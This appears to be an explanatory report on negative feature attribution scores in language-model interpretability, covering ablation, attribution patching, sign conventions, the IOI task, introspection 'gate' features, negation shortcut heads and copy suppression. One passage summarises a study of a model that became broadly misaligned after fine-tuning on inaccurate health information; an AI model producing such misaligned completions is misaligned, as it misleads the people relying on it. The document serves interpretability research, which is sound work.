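# Negative feature attribution scores: what they say about a feature's role in a model's behaviour

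## How attribution scores are computed and what their sign means

An attribution score measures how much one internal part of a neural network adds to a chosen metric. The metric is a single number computed from the network's output to measure its behaviour, such as its preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations a trained model carries out, use these scores to search the thousands or millions of internal variables in a language model for the few that matter in a given task. They often score features, which are directions inside the model that they treat as single variables. Many features match a recognisable concept.

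In this report, a feature's score is the value of the metric with the feature present minus its value with the feature removed. A positive score means removing the feature lowers the metric, while a negative score means removing it raises the metric, so by that measure the model does better without something it normally computes. Researchers have found sizeable negative scores since the early work on the subject, and these scores can arise in several quite different ways.

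### Residual stream, attention heads and logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

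The model carries a vector for each token position from input to output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. Apart from a normalisation step just before the unembedding, each logit is therefore also a sum, and we can ask how much each term contributes to it.

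The layers come in two kinds. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and add their outputs independently. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $j$. Two separable mechanisms are at work here. The query-key (QK) circuit produces the weights $A_{ij}$, and so decides which tokens the head attends to. The output-value (OV) circuit, the product $W_O W_V$, decides what the head writes, given the tokens it attends to. With the weights held fixed, the output is a linear function of the stream. Once the weights can move, it is far from linear, and a feature can then alter a head's output without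 being part of what the head copies.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Heads and whole layers are coarse units, and single neurons long looked like poor ones, because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

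$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of unit length, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error term, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found that the error term accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. They keep this term in the sum as a separate node, so the decomposition reproduces the model's activations exactly and leaves its behaviour unchanged.

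There are far more features than dimensions. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions at each position, while the reference release of SAEs for the model has 24,576 features at each layer, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI typically work with two million features.

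Researchers are again disputing whether features need an autoencoder at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and introduces an attribution method built on neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, but notes that most current tools still rely on learned features or other directions. The scoring formulas and the problem of interpreting a negative sign are the same for a neuron,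 an SAE feature or a head.

### The running task: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on negative scores comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI) to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with two names. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The correct answer is always the name that appears only once.

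The standard metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

Softmax divides every probability by the same total, so the logit difference also equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. However, the right name's mean probability was only 49 per cent. One weakness of the logit difference as a metric is that it ignores every token except the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a stricter test on 300 prompts of their own, in which the first word the model generated had to be the right name. The model passed 79.7 per cent of the time.

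Experiments usually pair each prompt with a second one that differs in a single detail. The prompt about the bag comes from Neel Nanda's essay *Attribution Patching* (2023), which pairs it with a version in which Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Circuits that only detect that a name should come next raise both names' logits about equally, so their effects cancel out of the logit difference. Some effects do not cancel, such as a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small that raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, a third of the total difference on these prompts. Nanda removes this bias by averaging over pairs in which the names are swapped.

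Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that John occurs twice. Others, the S-Inhibition Heads, use that information to steer later heads, the Name Mover Heads, away from John. The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer mainly by changing where other heads attend.

### The exact score: remove the feature and run the model again

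The direct way to score a feature is ablation. An experimenter runs the model on an input $x$, then runs it again with the feature's activation $a$ forced to some replacement value $a'$, and subtracts:

$$A = m(x) - m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big).$$

The "do" notation, from causal inference, marks an intervention that changes $a$ directly while keeping the input the same. For an SAE feature, the experimenter subtracts $(f_i - f_i')\,v_i$ from the residual stream at the chosen positions, leaves the other features and the error term unchanged, and recomputes all later layers.

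Removing a feature means replacing its activation with another value, usually one of three. The simplest is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used the average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name matters but keeps the information that a name is present. The third choice is the feature's activation on the corrupted prompt. This comparison is even narrower, because a feature with the same activation on both prompts scores exactly zero, however much the model depends on it.

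The exact score measures a feature's total effect, including how later layers respond to its absence. Marks and colleagues use the opposite sign and call this quantity the "indirect effect", a term from causal mediation analysis that can mislead newcomers. The direct effect is only what a component adds to the output logits without passing through later layers. Wang and colleagues measured something close to the direct effect by replacing each head's output only along paths to the logits that avoid other attention heads. Replacing heads 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head) sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads have positive scores. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10, the first two negative heads found in the task, raised it. Negative heads lower the logits of the tokens they attend to.

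A score of this kind is different from a correlation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features of GPT-2 Small that were more active when the model failed at IOI. The strongest had a mean activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones, and automatic labelling tools described it as a feature for cryptographic keys. It fired when the object being given was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts. When they set the feature to zero, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent (from three right answers to two). With accuracy as the metric, the feature's score is therefore slightly positive, although its correlation with failure would suggest a large negative score.

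### Estimating the score from a gradient

Exact scoring takes a separate run of the model for every feature, which is slow when there are tens of thousands of features, many token positions and hundreds of prompts. Attribution patching, the method that Nanda proposed, estimates all the scores together. It treats the metric as a straight line in the activation, with the slope given by the gradient. By a first-order Taylor expansion,

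$$m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big) \approx m(x) + (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a m ,$$

and therefore

$$\hat{A} = (a - a')\cdot \nabla_a m .$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Nanda estimated that scoring each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster this way. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to the connections between components, and Marks and colleagues applied it to SAE features. More recently, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same product of gradient and change in activation to score SAE features on the IOI logit difference.

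These versions differ in one detail, which is the run they start from. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run and estimates the effect of putting in one clean activation. Marks et al. and Syed et al. start from the clean run and estimate the effect of putting in a corrupted activation. Nanda's procedure tests whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer, while the other tests whether it is necessary for that answer. A feature can get different scores from the two procedures because the rest of the model is in a different state.

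For an SAE feature the estimate splits into two factors:

$$\hat{A}_i = (f_i - f_i')\,\big(v_i \cdot \nabla_x m\big).$$

The attribution score multiplies the change in the feature's activation (original minus replacement) by the slope of the metric along the feature's direction. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so when the replacement is zero, the change cannot be negative and the slope alone determines the score's sign. When the replacement is an average or comes from a second prompt, the original activation can be lower than the replacement. A feature whose direction favours the right answer then gets a negative score.

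A straight line fits badly where the metric curves. Integrated gradients, an older technique that Marks and colleagues adopted for most of their experiments, averages the gradient over $N$ points on the line between the two activations:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{IG}} = (a - a')\cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m \,\Big|_{\,a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')} .$$

Marks and colleagues use ten points. Their printed formula omits the factor $1/N$, which affects the size of a score but never its sign. As $N$ grows, the estimate for a single feature approaches the exact score, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method takes more computation because two features in different layers need separate passes when one depends on the other.

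A variant that needs less compute moves the whole input in steps from corrupted to clean, which lets it score all components at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes both this variant and relevance patching, the method of *RelP* (2025). Relevance patching replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. All of these methods are approximations, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns that an estimated score can have the opposite sign to the true causal effect.

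### A negative score worked by hand

Suppose that the residual stream at the final position has only two dimensions, and that the first coordinate is Mary's logit and the second is John's. The metric is the first coordinate minus the second. Two features are active. Feature P has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 4. Feature Q has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. The stream is

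$$4\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (7, 4),$$

and the logit difference is 7 − 4 = 3.

Setting Q to zero leaves (4, 0), with a logit difference of 4, so the exact score of Q is 3 − 4 = −1. Setting P to zero leaves (3, 4), with a logit difference of −1, so the exact score of P is 3 − (−1) = 4. Attribution patching gives the same scores. For Q, the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream is (1, −1), and its dot product with Q's direction is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Multiplying this by Q's activation of 5 gives −1.

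In this example, feature Q adds 3 to Mary's logit, so it does not suppress the right answer. Its score is negative because it also adds 4 to John's logit. If the metric were Mary's logit alone, the score would be +3.

The estimates agree with the exact score here because the toy model is linear. They differ if a later layer responds to a feature R by adding $r^2/2$ to John's logit, where $r$ is R's activation. If Mary's logit is 5 and $r$ is 2, the logit difference is 5 − 2 = 3 with R present and 5 with R at zero, so the exact score is −2. The gradient at $r = 2$ is −2, and multiplying it by the change in activation, also 2, gives an attribution-patching estimate of −4, twice the true size. Integrated gradients with ten points averages the gradient at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. That average is −0.9, and multiplying it by 2 gives −1.8. All three scores are negative in this case and differ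 only in size.

### Published signs follow different conventions

The same finding can have a positive or negative score, depending on how the score is defined. Syed and colleagues subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one and multiply by the gradient, so their score estimates the change that corruption causes. In their IOI results, connections from the Name Mover Heads, which produce the right name, have largely negative scores, while connections from the heads that work against that name have largely positive ones. A reader who takes "negative" to mean "works against the answer" would mix up the two groups.

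*Sparse Feature Circuits* reverses the usual sign convention in two places, and the reversals can cancel. It defines a feature's effect as the metric after patching minus the metric before, the opposite of present minus removed. In its example, the clean prompt is "The teacher", the patch prompt is "The teachers", and the metric is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", which is the patch prompt's answer minus the clean prompt's. If a feature for singular nouns puts "is" ahead of "are" by 2 units of log-probability, and patching it cuts the lead to 0.5, the metric goes from −2 to −0.5, an effect of +1.5. The usual convention, with the metric as right answer minus wrong and the score as present minus removed, gives 2 − 0.5, which is also +1.5.

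Dupre la Tour and Mossing score a feature by how much log-loss rises when they replace its activation with its average. Log-loss is negative log-probability, so a positive score means that the feature's activation made the text the model produced more likely. That text is often an example of unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, they used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and compared each feature's score on 35 misaligned completions with its score on aligned completions of the same prompts. A positive difference means that the feature favours the misaligned text over the aligned text. Whether a feature with a negative score is harmful therefore depends on which behaviour the metric measures.

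The table gives the conversion for each source. "Keep" means that the published number already has the sign of present minus removed.

| Source | Published quantity | A part that favours the right or target answer scores | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | (clean − corrupted activation) × gradient | positive | keep |
| Elimadi | the same product, summed over chosen token positions | positive | keep |
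| Syed and colleagues | (corrupted − clean activation) × gradient | negative | reverse |
| Marks and colleagues, general definition | metric after patching − metric before | negative, if the metric is right minus wrong | reverse |
| Marks and colleagues, verb examples | the same, with the patch prompt's answer minus the clean prompt's as metric | positive | keep, and read the metric as right minus wrong |
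| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | log-loss after removal − log-loss before | positive | keep, with log-probability as the metric |

Many studies discard the sign after computing it. Syed and colleagues rank connections by absolute score, Marks and colleagues keep every feature whose effect exceeds a threshold in either direction, and Elimadi counts how many features make up a given share of the total absolute attribution. In Elimadi's ordinary GPT-2 Small, trained further on web text, 48 of the 1,612 features active at the relevant positions in IOI made up half of that total, counting supporting and opposing features together. Other selection rules exclude negative features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing pick the features with the largest signed difference in score, and *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) defines a circuit as the top 1 per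 cent of units by score. A strongly negative feature may therefore rank near the top of one study's list and be missing from another's, even if both computed the same score for it.

### Four readings of a negative score

With the sign converted, a large negative score still has at least four possible explanations:

- The feature supports a competing answer, such as "John" in the example, and its removal takes support away from that rival.
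- The feature does useful work on other inputs, or on some other aspect of the prediction, that the chosen task and metric do not register.
- The feature acts through the QK circuit and draws an attention head towards the wrong token, so that the head copies the wrong information.
- The sign comes from the measurement, whether from the metric, the replacement value, the gradient estimate or the way later layers compensate for the removal.

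## The reading that a negative feature supports a competing answer

The simplest explanation of a negative score is that the feature supports a rival answer, as feature Q did in the worked example. If this is true of a feature in a real model, removing the feature should raise the metric, and strengthening it should push the model towards the rival answer. Researchers have tested these predictions most closely on reports of injected concepts and answers to negated questions.

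### How a feature favours a rival in the logits

For a feature at the final token position, the direct effect on the logit difference, compared with a replacement value of zero, is

$$D_i = \frac{f_i}{s}\,\big(v_i \cdot u_{\text{right}} - v_i \cdot u_{\text{rival}}\big).$$

Here $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{rival}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens, and $s$ is the positive scale of the final normalisation step, held at its value on that input. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, doesn't require a gradient or a second run of the model. An active SAE feature has a negative direct effect exactly when its direction has a larger dot product with the rival token's vector than with the right token's.

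A feature can meet that condition by raising the rival or by lowering the right answer. Suppose "Mary", "John" and "the" are the only possible next tokens and start with equal logits, so each has a probability of one third. A feature that adds 0.8 to John's logit brings the logit difference to −0.8, with Mary at 24 per cent, John at 53 and "the" at 24. A feature that subtracts 0.8 from Mary's logit also gives −0.8, but with Mary at 18 per cent and the other two at 41 each. Although the scores are the same, turning up the first feature makes the model output "John", while turning up the second only stops it from outputting "Mary". The prediction about amplification therefore applies only to features that raise the rival.

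The logit difference cannot separate these cases. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so "raising" and "lowering" only have meaning relative to the rest of the vocabulary. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison by projecting a neuron's output weights onto all the tokens. Prediction neurons strongly raise a small set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, and barely affect the others, while suppression neurons strongly lower a small set. In 11 models, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) finds prediction neurons from about the middle layer onwards, with suppression neurons overtaking them towards the end. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also finds both types mainly in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

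Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set of tokens they suppress. Such a neuron will often score negatively on the right answer without supporting any particular competing answer. The same is true of copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the logit of a token that the model was about to repeat.

### Features that promote a default "No"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the most detailed example of features that support a competing answer. The researchers tested whether Google's Gemma3-27B can report a change made to its own activations. For a concept such as "bread", they took the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They added four times this vector to the residual stream at layer 37 of 62, then asked the model whether it detected an injected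 thought. Another language model judged the replies. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injection in 38.2 per cent of trials with one and in no trials without one.

The researchers used transcoders to find the features involved. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse features. The researchers calculated each feature's direct effect on the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, and took the 200 features with the most negative effects as candidate "gates". The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, it was most active when there was no injection, and its activation fell as the injected vector grew stronger, whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector.

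The main result looks backwards at first. When the researchers "ablated" the gates on injected prompts, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, although removing support for "No" ought to produce more "Yes" answers. The explanation is the replacement value. To ablate a feature here meant to set it to its activation on the same prompt without an injection. The injection had pushed the gates down, so this ablation turned them back up. In both directions, the researchers added

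$$\Delta = (T - F)\,v$$

to the MLP output, where $F$ is the feature's current activation, $T$ the target activation and $v$ the feature's direction. The opposite intervention, which they call patching, gave the gates their lowered activations on prompts with no injection.

| Features changed | Prompt | Activations set to | Share of trials in which the model reports an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
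| Up to 200 gates, which promote "No" | injected | values without injection (gates rise) | falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| The same gates | not injected | values with injection (gates fall) | rises to at most 25.1% |
| The 200 features that most promote "Yes" | injected | values without injection | no meaningful change |
| The same "Yes" features | not injected | values with injection | stays near zero |

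Both gate experiments fit this reading. Turning the gates up produced the rival answer, "No", and turning them down produced "Yes". The second result also shows that a higher metric does not always mean better behaviour, because nothing had been injected and every extra "Yes" was false. The gates support "No", which is wrong on injected prompts and right on the others. Neither experiment set the gates to zero on an injected prompt, which would have been the most literal test of whether removing them improves detection.

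The study also shows that the sign of a score can depend on the replacement value. With detection as the metric and the uninjected activation as the replacement, the gates' joint score on injected prompts is +29.4 percentage points (39.5 − 10.1), even though each gate has a negative direct effect on "Yes" minus "No". The gates are less active with the injection than without it, so the change in activation is negative. The slope is also negative, so the product is positive.

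### What the direct effect missed

At the other end of the ranking, neither intervention on the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" changed detection, even though their direct effects made them look like the natural counterparts of the gates. Several respond to emphatic turns in informal writing, such as interjections of surprise. However, replacing a feature's injected activation with its uninjected one tests only the difference between the two, so a feature that supports "Yes" equally in both conditions would also show no effect.

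The researchers give a general reason for such mismatches. Let $L$ be the output being explained and $\alpha$ the strength of the injection. For the features $f$ in one layer, with activations $A_f$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_f \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial \alpha} + \text{an error term}.$$

The first factor is the feature's influence on the output, and the second is its response to the injection. A feature needs both to explain the change in behaviour, and some features have only one. When the researchers summed the product of the two factors over a range of strengths for the "bread" vector, the same layer-45 gate was a major contributor. In an experiment that did not use features, they replaced the output of each MLP layer after the injection with its uninjected average. Replacing layer 45's output reduced detection the most, from 39.0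 to 24.2 per cent.

Direct effects also don't show what lowers the gates' activation. The researchers looked for earlier features whose activation grew with the injection and whose directions opposed the gates' inputs, and called them "evidence carriers". Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Resetting all the carriers to their uninjected values roughly doubled the top gate's activation for six example concepts, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. The carriers favour "Yes" by suppressing features that favour "No", and a projection onto the logits misses this indirect effect. Each carrier contributes very little. Detection fell from 38.6 to 13.8 per cent only after the researchers had reset 441,000 of them, whereas resetting fewer than 200 gates produced a larger fall.

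The gates mainly affect whether the model reports an injection, and have less effect on whether it can name the concept. When the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time, and 46.2 per cent of the time with the gates turned back up. The top gate's response to injection was much weaker in the base model, before post-training, which suggests that the default "No" comes largely from that training.

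Most of this evidence comes from one model and one set of transcoders. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation, and that the earlier work relied on a language model as judge and on a cut-off in attribution scores. They asked three smaller models, from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families, to choose which of ten positions contained an injection or to answer "none", and read the choice from the logits. In each model they found sets of 32 attention heads that controlled whether it reported any position. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from an uninjected run produced more "none" answers, and inserting their outputs from an injected run into a clean prompt produced more reports. This supports the idea of a switch between a default denial and a report, but the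 switch consists of different components from those in the earlier work. In Gemma3-27B, disabling any single attention layer had little effect on detection.

A separate dispute concerns what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection is accurate but questions whether the model represents its own states or is only sensitive to something irregular. The gates would promote "No" in either case.

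### Late attention layers that ignore "not"

Negated prompts are a more familiar source of competing answers. A correct answer to "An animal that is not an amphibian is" would be "dog", but the word "amphibian" is associated with "frog". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were negated, and used them to test six base models of around 7 billion parameters. The models ranked the right answer above the competing one on 91.8 to 96.5 per cent of the ordinary prompts but on only 45.2 to 57.6 per cent of the negated ones. Negation still moved the logit difference towards the right answer in at least 95 per cent of pairs, but often by too little to put that answer ahead.

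Zhou and colleagues then disabled attention in the later layers. Their method, Attention Sink, lets a head attend only to the current token and the first token of the text, so that it can no longer bring in information from the words between. They applied it to every attention layer from a chosen depth to the end of the model:

| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention disabled | First layer disabled |
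|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

This confirms the first prediction in all six models, since removing the components that favour "frog" makes the model prefer "dog" more often. The gains are somewhat inflated because the table gives the best starting layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut attention heads", but they disabled whole layers of attention, so the negative score applies to the group as a whole and may not hold for each head in it. A narrower test on Llama-3.1 helps to locate the harmful layers. Disabling a few layers around layer 14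 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, disabling those around layer 17 improved it, and disabling much later ones made little difference.

The same paper introduces a contrastive attribution score, which serves a different purpose. It projects a component's normalised output $x$ onto the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, and subtracts the result on the ordinary prompt from the result on the negated one:

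$$C(x, P) = \text{LN}(x) \cdot (u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{frog}}), \qquad \text{score} = C(x, P_{\text{negated}}) - C(x, P_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

(The printed formula multiplies by the unembedding matrix a second time, which the dimensions do not allow.) Zhou and colleagues used this score to find MLP layers and SAE features that promote the right answer under negation. They did not use it to find the shortcut heads, and it could easily miss them. A head that raises the logit of "frog" by 2 relative to the other answer on both prompts has a direct effect of −2 on the negated prompt but a contrastive score of zero, because the subtraction cancels any effect that is the same with and without "not".

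The helpful components mostly promote the right answer. Zhou and colleagues projected the outputs of the middle attention layers onto the vocabulary and had a language model label the results. In more than 80 per cent of examples, the most promoted tokens included some related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In just over 30 per cent, the most suppressed tokens included some related to the excluded concept.

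### When removing the rival's support is not enough

Newer and larger models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases.

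In Gemma 3-12B, part of the support for "Madrid" came from attention heads that read the word "Spain". When the model changed its answer under negation, one such head's attention to this kind of token fell from 36.3 per cent on ordinary prompts to 8.6 per cent on negated ones. When the model kept the same answer, the share fell only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. Restoring the heads' original output from these tokens increased the preference for "Madrid", as the second prediction requires.

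Removing that output had a much smaller effect than this reading might suggest. Among cases where the model had repeated its answer, deleting the selected heads' contribution from these tokens reduced repetition from 100 to 94.9 per cent. Yoon and colleagues also selected MLP neurons that raise an alternative such as "Paris", and doubled the change that negation causes in them. This reduced repetition to 58.6 per cent, or 57.6 per cent when combined with the first intervention. The two interventions are not directly comparable, because the first removed the contribution of a few heads and the second amplified the change in a larger group of neurons. Still, the results show that a component can support a competing answer but account for only a small part of that answer's lead.

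Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found the same gap with SAE features in multiple-choice questions. They tested Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on eight datasets. After screening out features that tracked the prompt's format or the order of the options, they used direct logit attribution to select features aligned with either the right letter or the strongest wrong one. They then set each feature's activation to zero or to its average, or increased it. Interventions at the question and the answer options corrected 0.189 per cent of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058 per cent for randomly chosen active features. The direction of the effect often changed when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

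These figures count only partly against the reading, because they pool features that favour the right answer with features that favour the wrong one, and removals with amplifications. Many of the interventions would therefore not be expected to help even if the reading were right. Using direct attribution at the question and the options is also a problem, because a feature at an earlier position has no direct path to the logits at the final position and can affect them only through attention. At the final token, where the direct path exists, 2,500 interventions on the selected features corrected two answers and made nine correct ones wrong.

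Using features with a larger influence on the logits did not solve the problem. Features chosen by an existing hallucination-detection method changed the margin between the correct answer letter and the strongest wrong one by 1.76 on average at the final token, compared with 0.154 for the selected features. Over 3,650 interventions, they corrected five answers and made nine correct answers wrong.

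Many of the wrong answers also had too high a probability for one small change to reverse them. On 39.3 per cent of all test prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70. In those cases, the right letter's logit is at least ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, below the wrong one's. Interventions at the question and options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, so removing a feature that supported the wrong letter would usually narrow the gap without changing the answer.

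## The reading that a negative feature does useful work outside the task

A component can lower the metric on a test because it does something useful that the test doesn't measure. Training adjusts a language model to reduce its average log-loss over a vast range of text, and a task such as IOI covers a tiny part of that range. If an attention head raised the average loss, training could shrink its output weights until the harm disappeared. A head that still hurts performance on a narrow test after training may therefore help on other text. This argument is only a reason to look for a hidden benefit. The best evidence that one exists comes from a single head in GPT-2 Small.

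*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7, also written L10H7, does on ordinary text and why it looks harmful on IOI. The head is one of the two negative heads from the original IOI study, which had suggested that such heads hedge against confident mistakes.

### How copy suppression works

Words in a text often repeat, so after "All's fair in love and" the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict another "love". In response, head 10.7's QK circuit directs attention from the final position back to the earlier "love", and its OV circuit writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including "war". McDougall and colleagues call this process copy suppression.

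They looked for it in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 per cent of positions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80 per cent of the sample, a single earlier token was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the head suppressed a second "Adobe", and the next word was "passwords".

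### Evidence from the head's weights

The head's weights show whether this behaviour is general. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to that token alone:

$$W_U\,(W_O W_V)\,E .$$

Here $E$ represents each token by the first MLP layer's output for it, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Column $i$ gives the change in every logit when the head attends to token $i$, so the diagonal entry is the token's effect on its own logit. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, this entry was among the ten most negative of the roughly 50,000 in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, tokens that received more than 10 per cent of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 per cent of cases.

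A similar matrix describes the QK circuit:

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,E .$$

Row $i$ gives the attention score that a prediction of token $i$ would assign to each token in the context. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, so a prediction of "love" makes the head attend to "love". GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, so a head that only matched identical tokens might also pass this test. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced the prediction with the token's own representation, and the match became much weaker.

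Their last test removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They replaced its output from each attended token with an average, except for the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model predicted most strongly. From those tokens they kept only the part of the output that lowered the token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence $D$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

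$$\text{share preserved} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{whole direct effect removed}}} .$$

Applying both restrictions preserved 76.9 per cent. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1 per cent, and restricting only which tokens it reads preserved 95.2 per cent.

Copy suppression accounts for 82 per cent of the head's average effect on the loss, but for only 45 per cent when increases and decreases at different positions can't cancel. The two restrictions also preserve more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although the combined figure is highest for head 10.7. How the head chooses a token, through its QK circuit, is much less clear than what it does to the token. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the direction in the stream that predicts each token, they preserved 25 per cent of the effect.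 Adding related word forms and fitting two extra numbers for each token raised this to 61 per cent.

### Why a useful head scores negatively on IOI

In the prompt about the bag, the Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output. Because this confidently predicts a word already in the text, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. "Mary" is the correct answer, so removing the head raises the logit difference and the head gets a negative score. The suppression is usually too weak to change the model's answer.

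A short calculation shows when suppression pays. Suppose that the model gives a copied token probability $p$, and that the token turns out to be right on a share $q$ of such occasions. Lowering its logit by a small amount $\delta$ changes the average log-loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\delta\,(p - q).$$

Suppression lowers the loss when the model is overconfident in its copies ($p > q$) and raises it otherwise. In the IOI prompts where the model copies the indirect object, the copy is right every time, so $q$ is 1 and suppression can only raise the loss.

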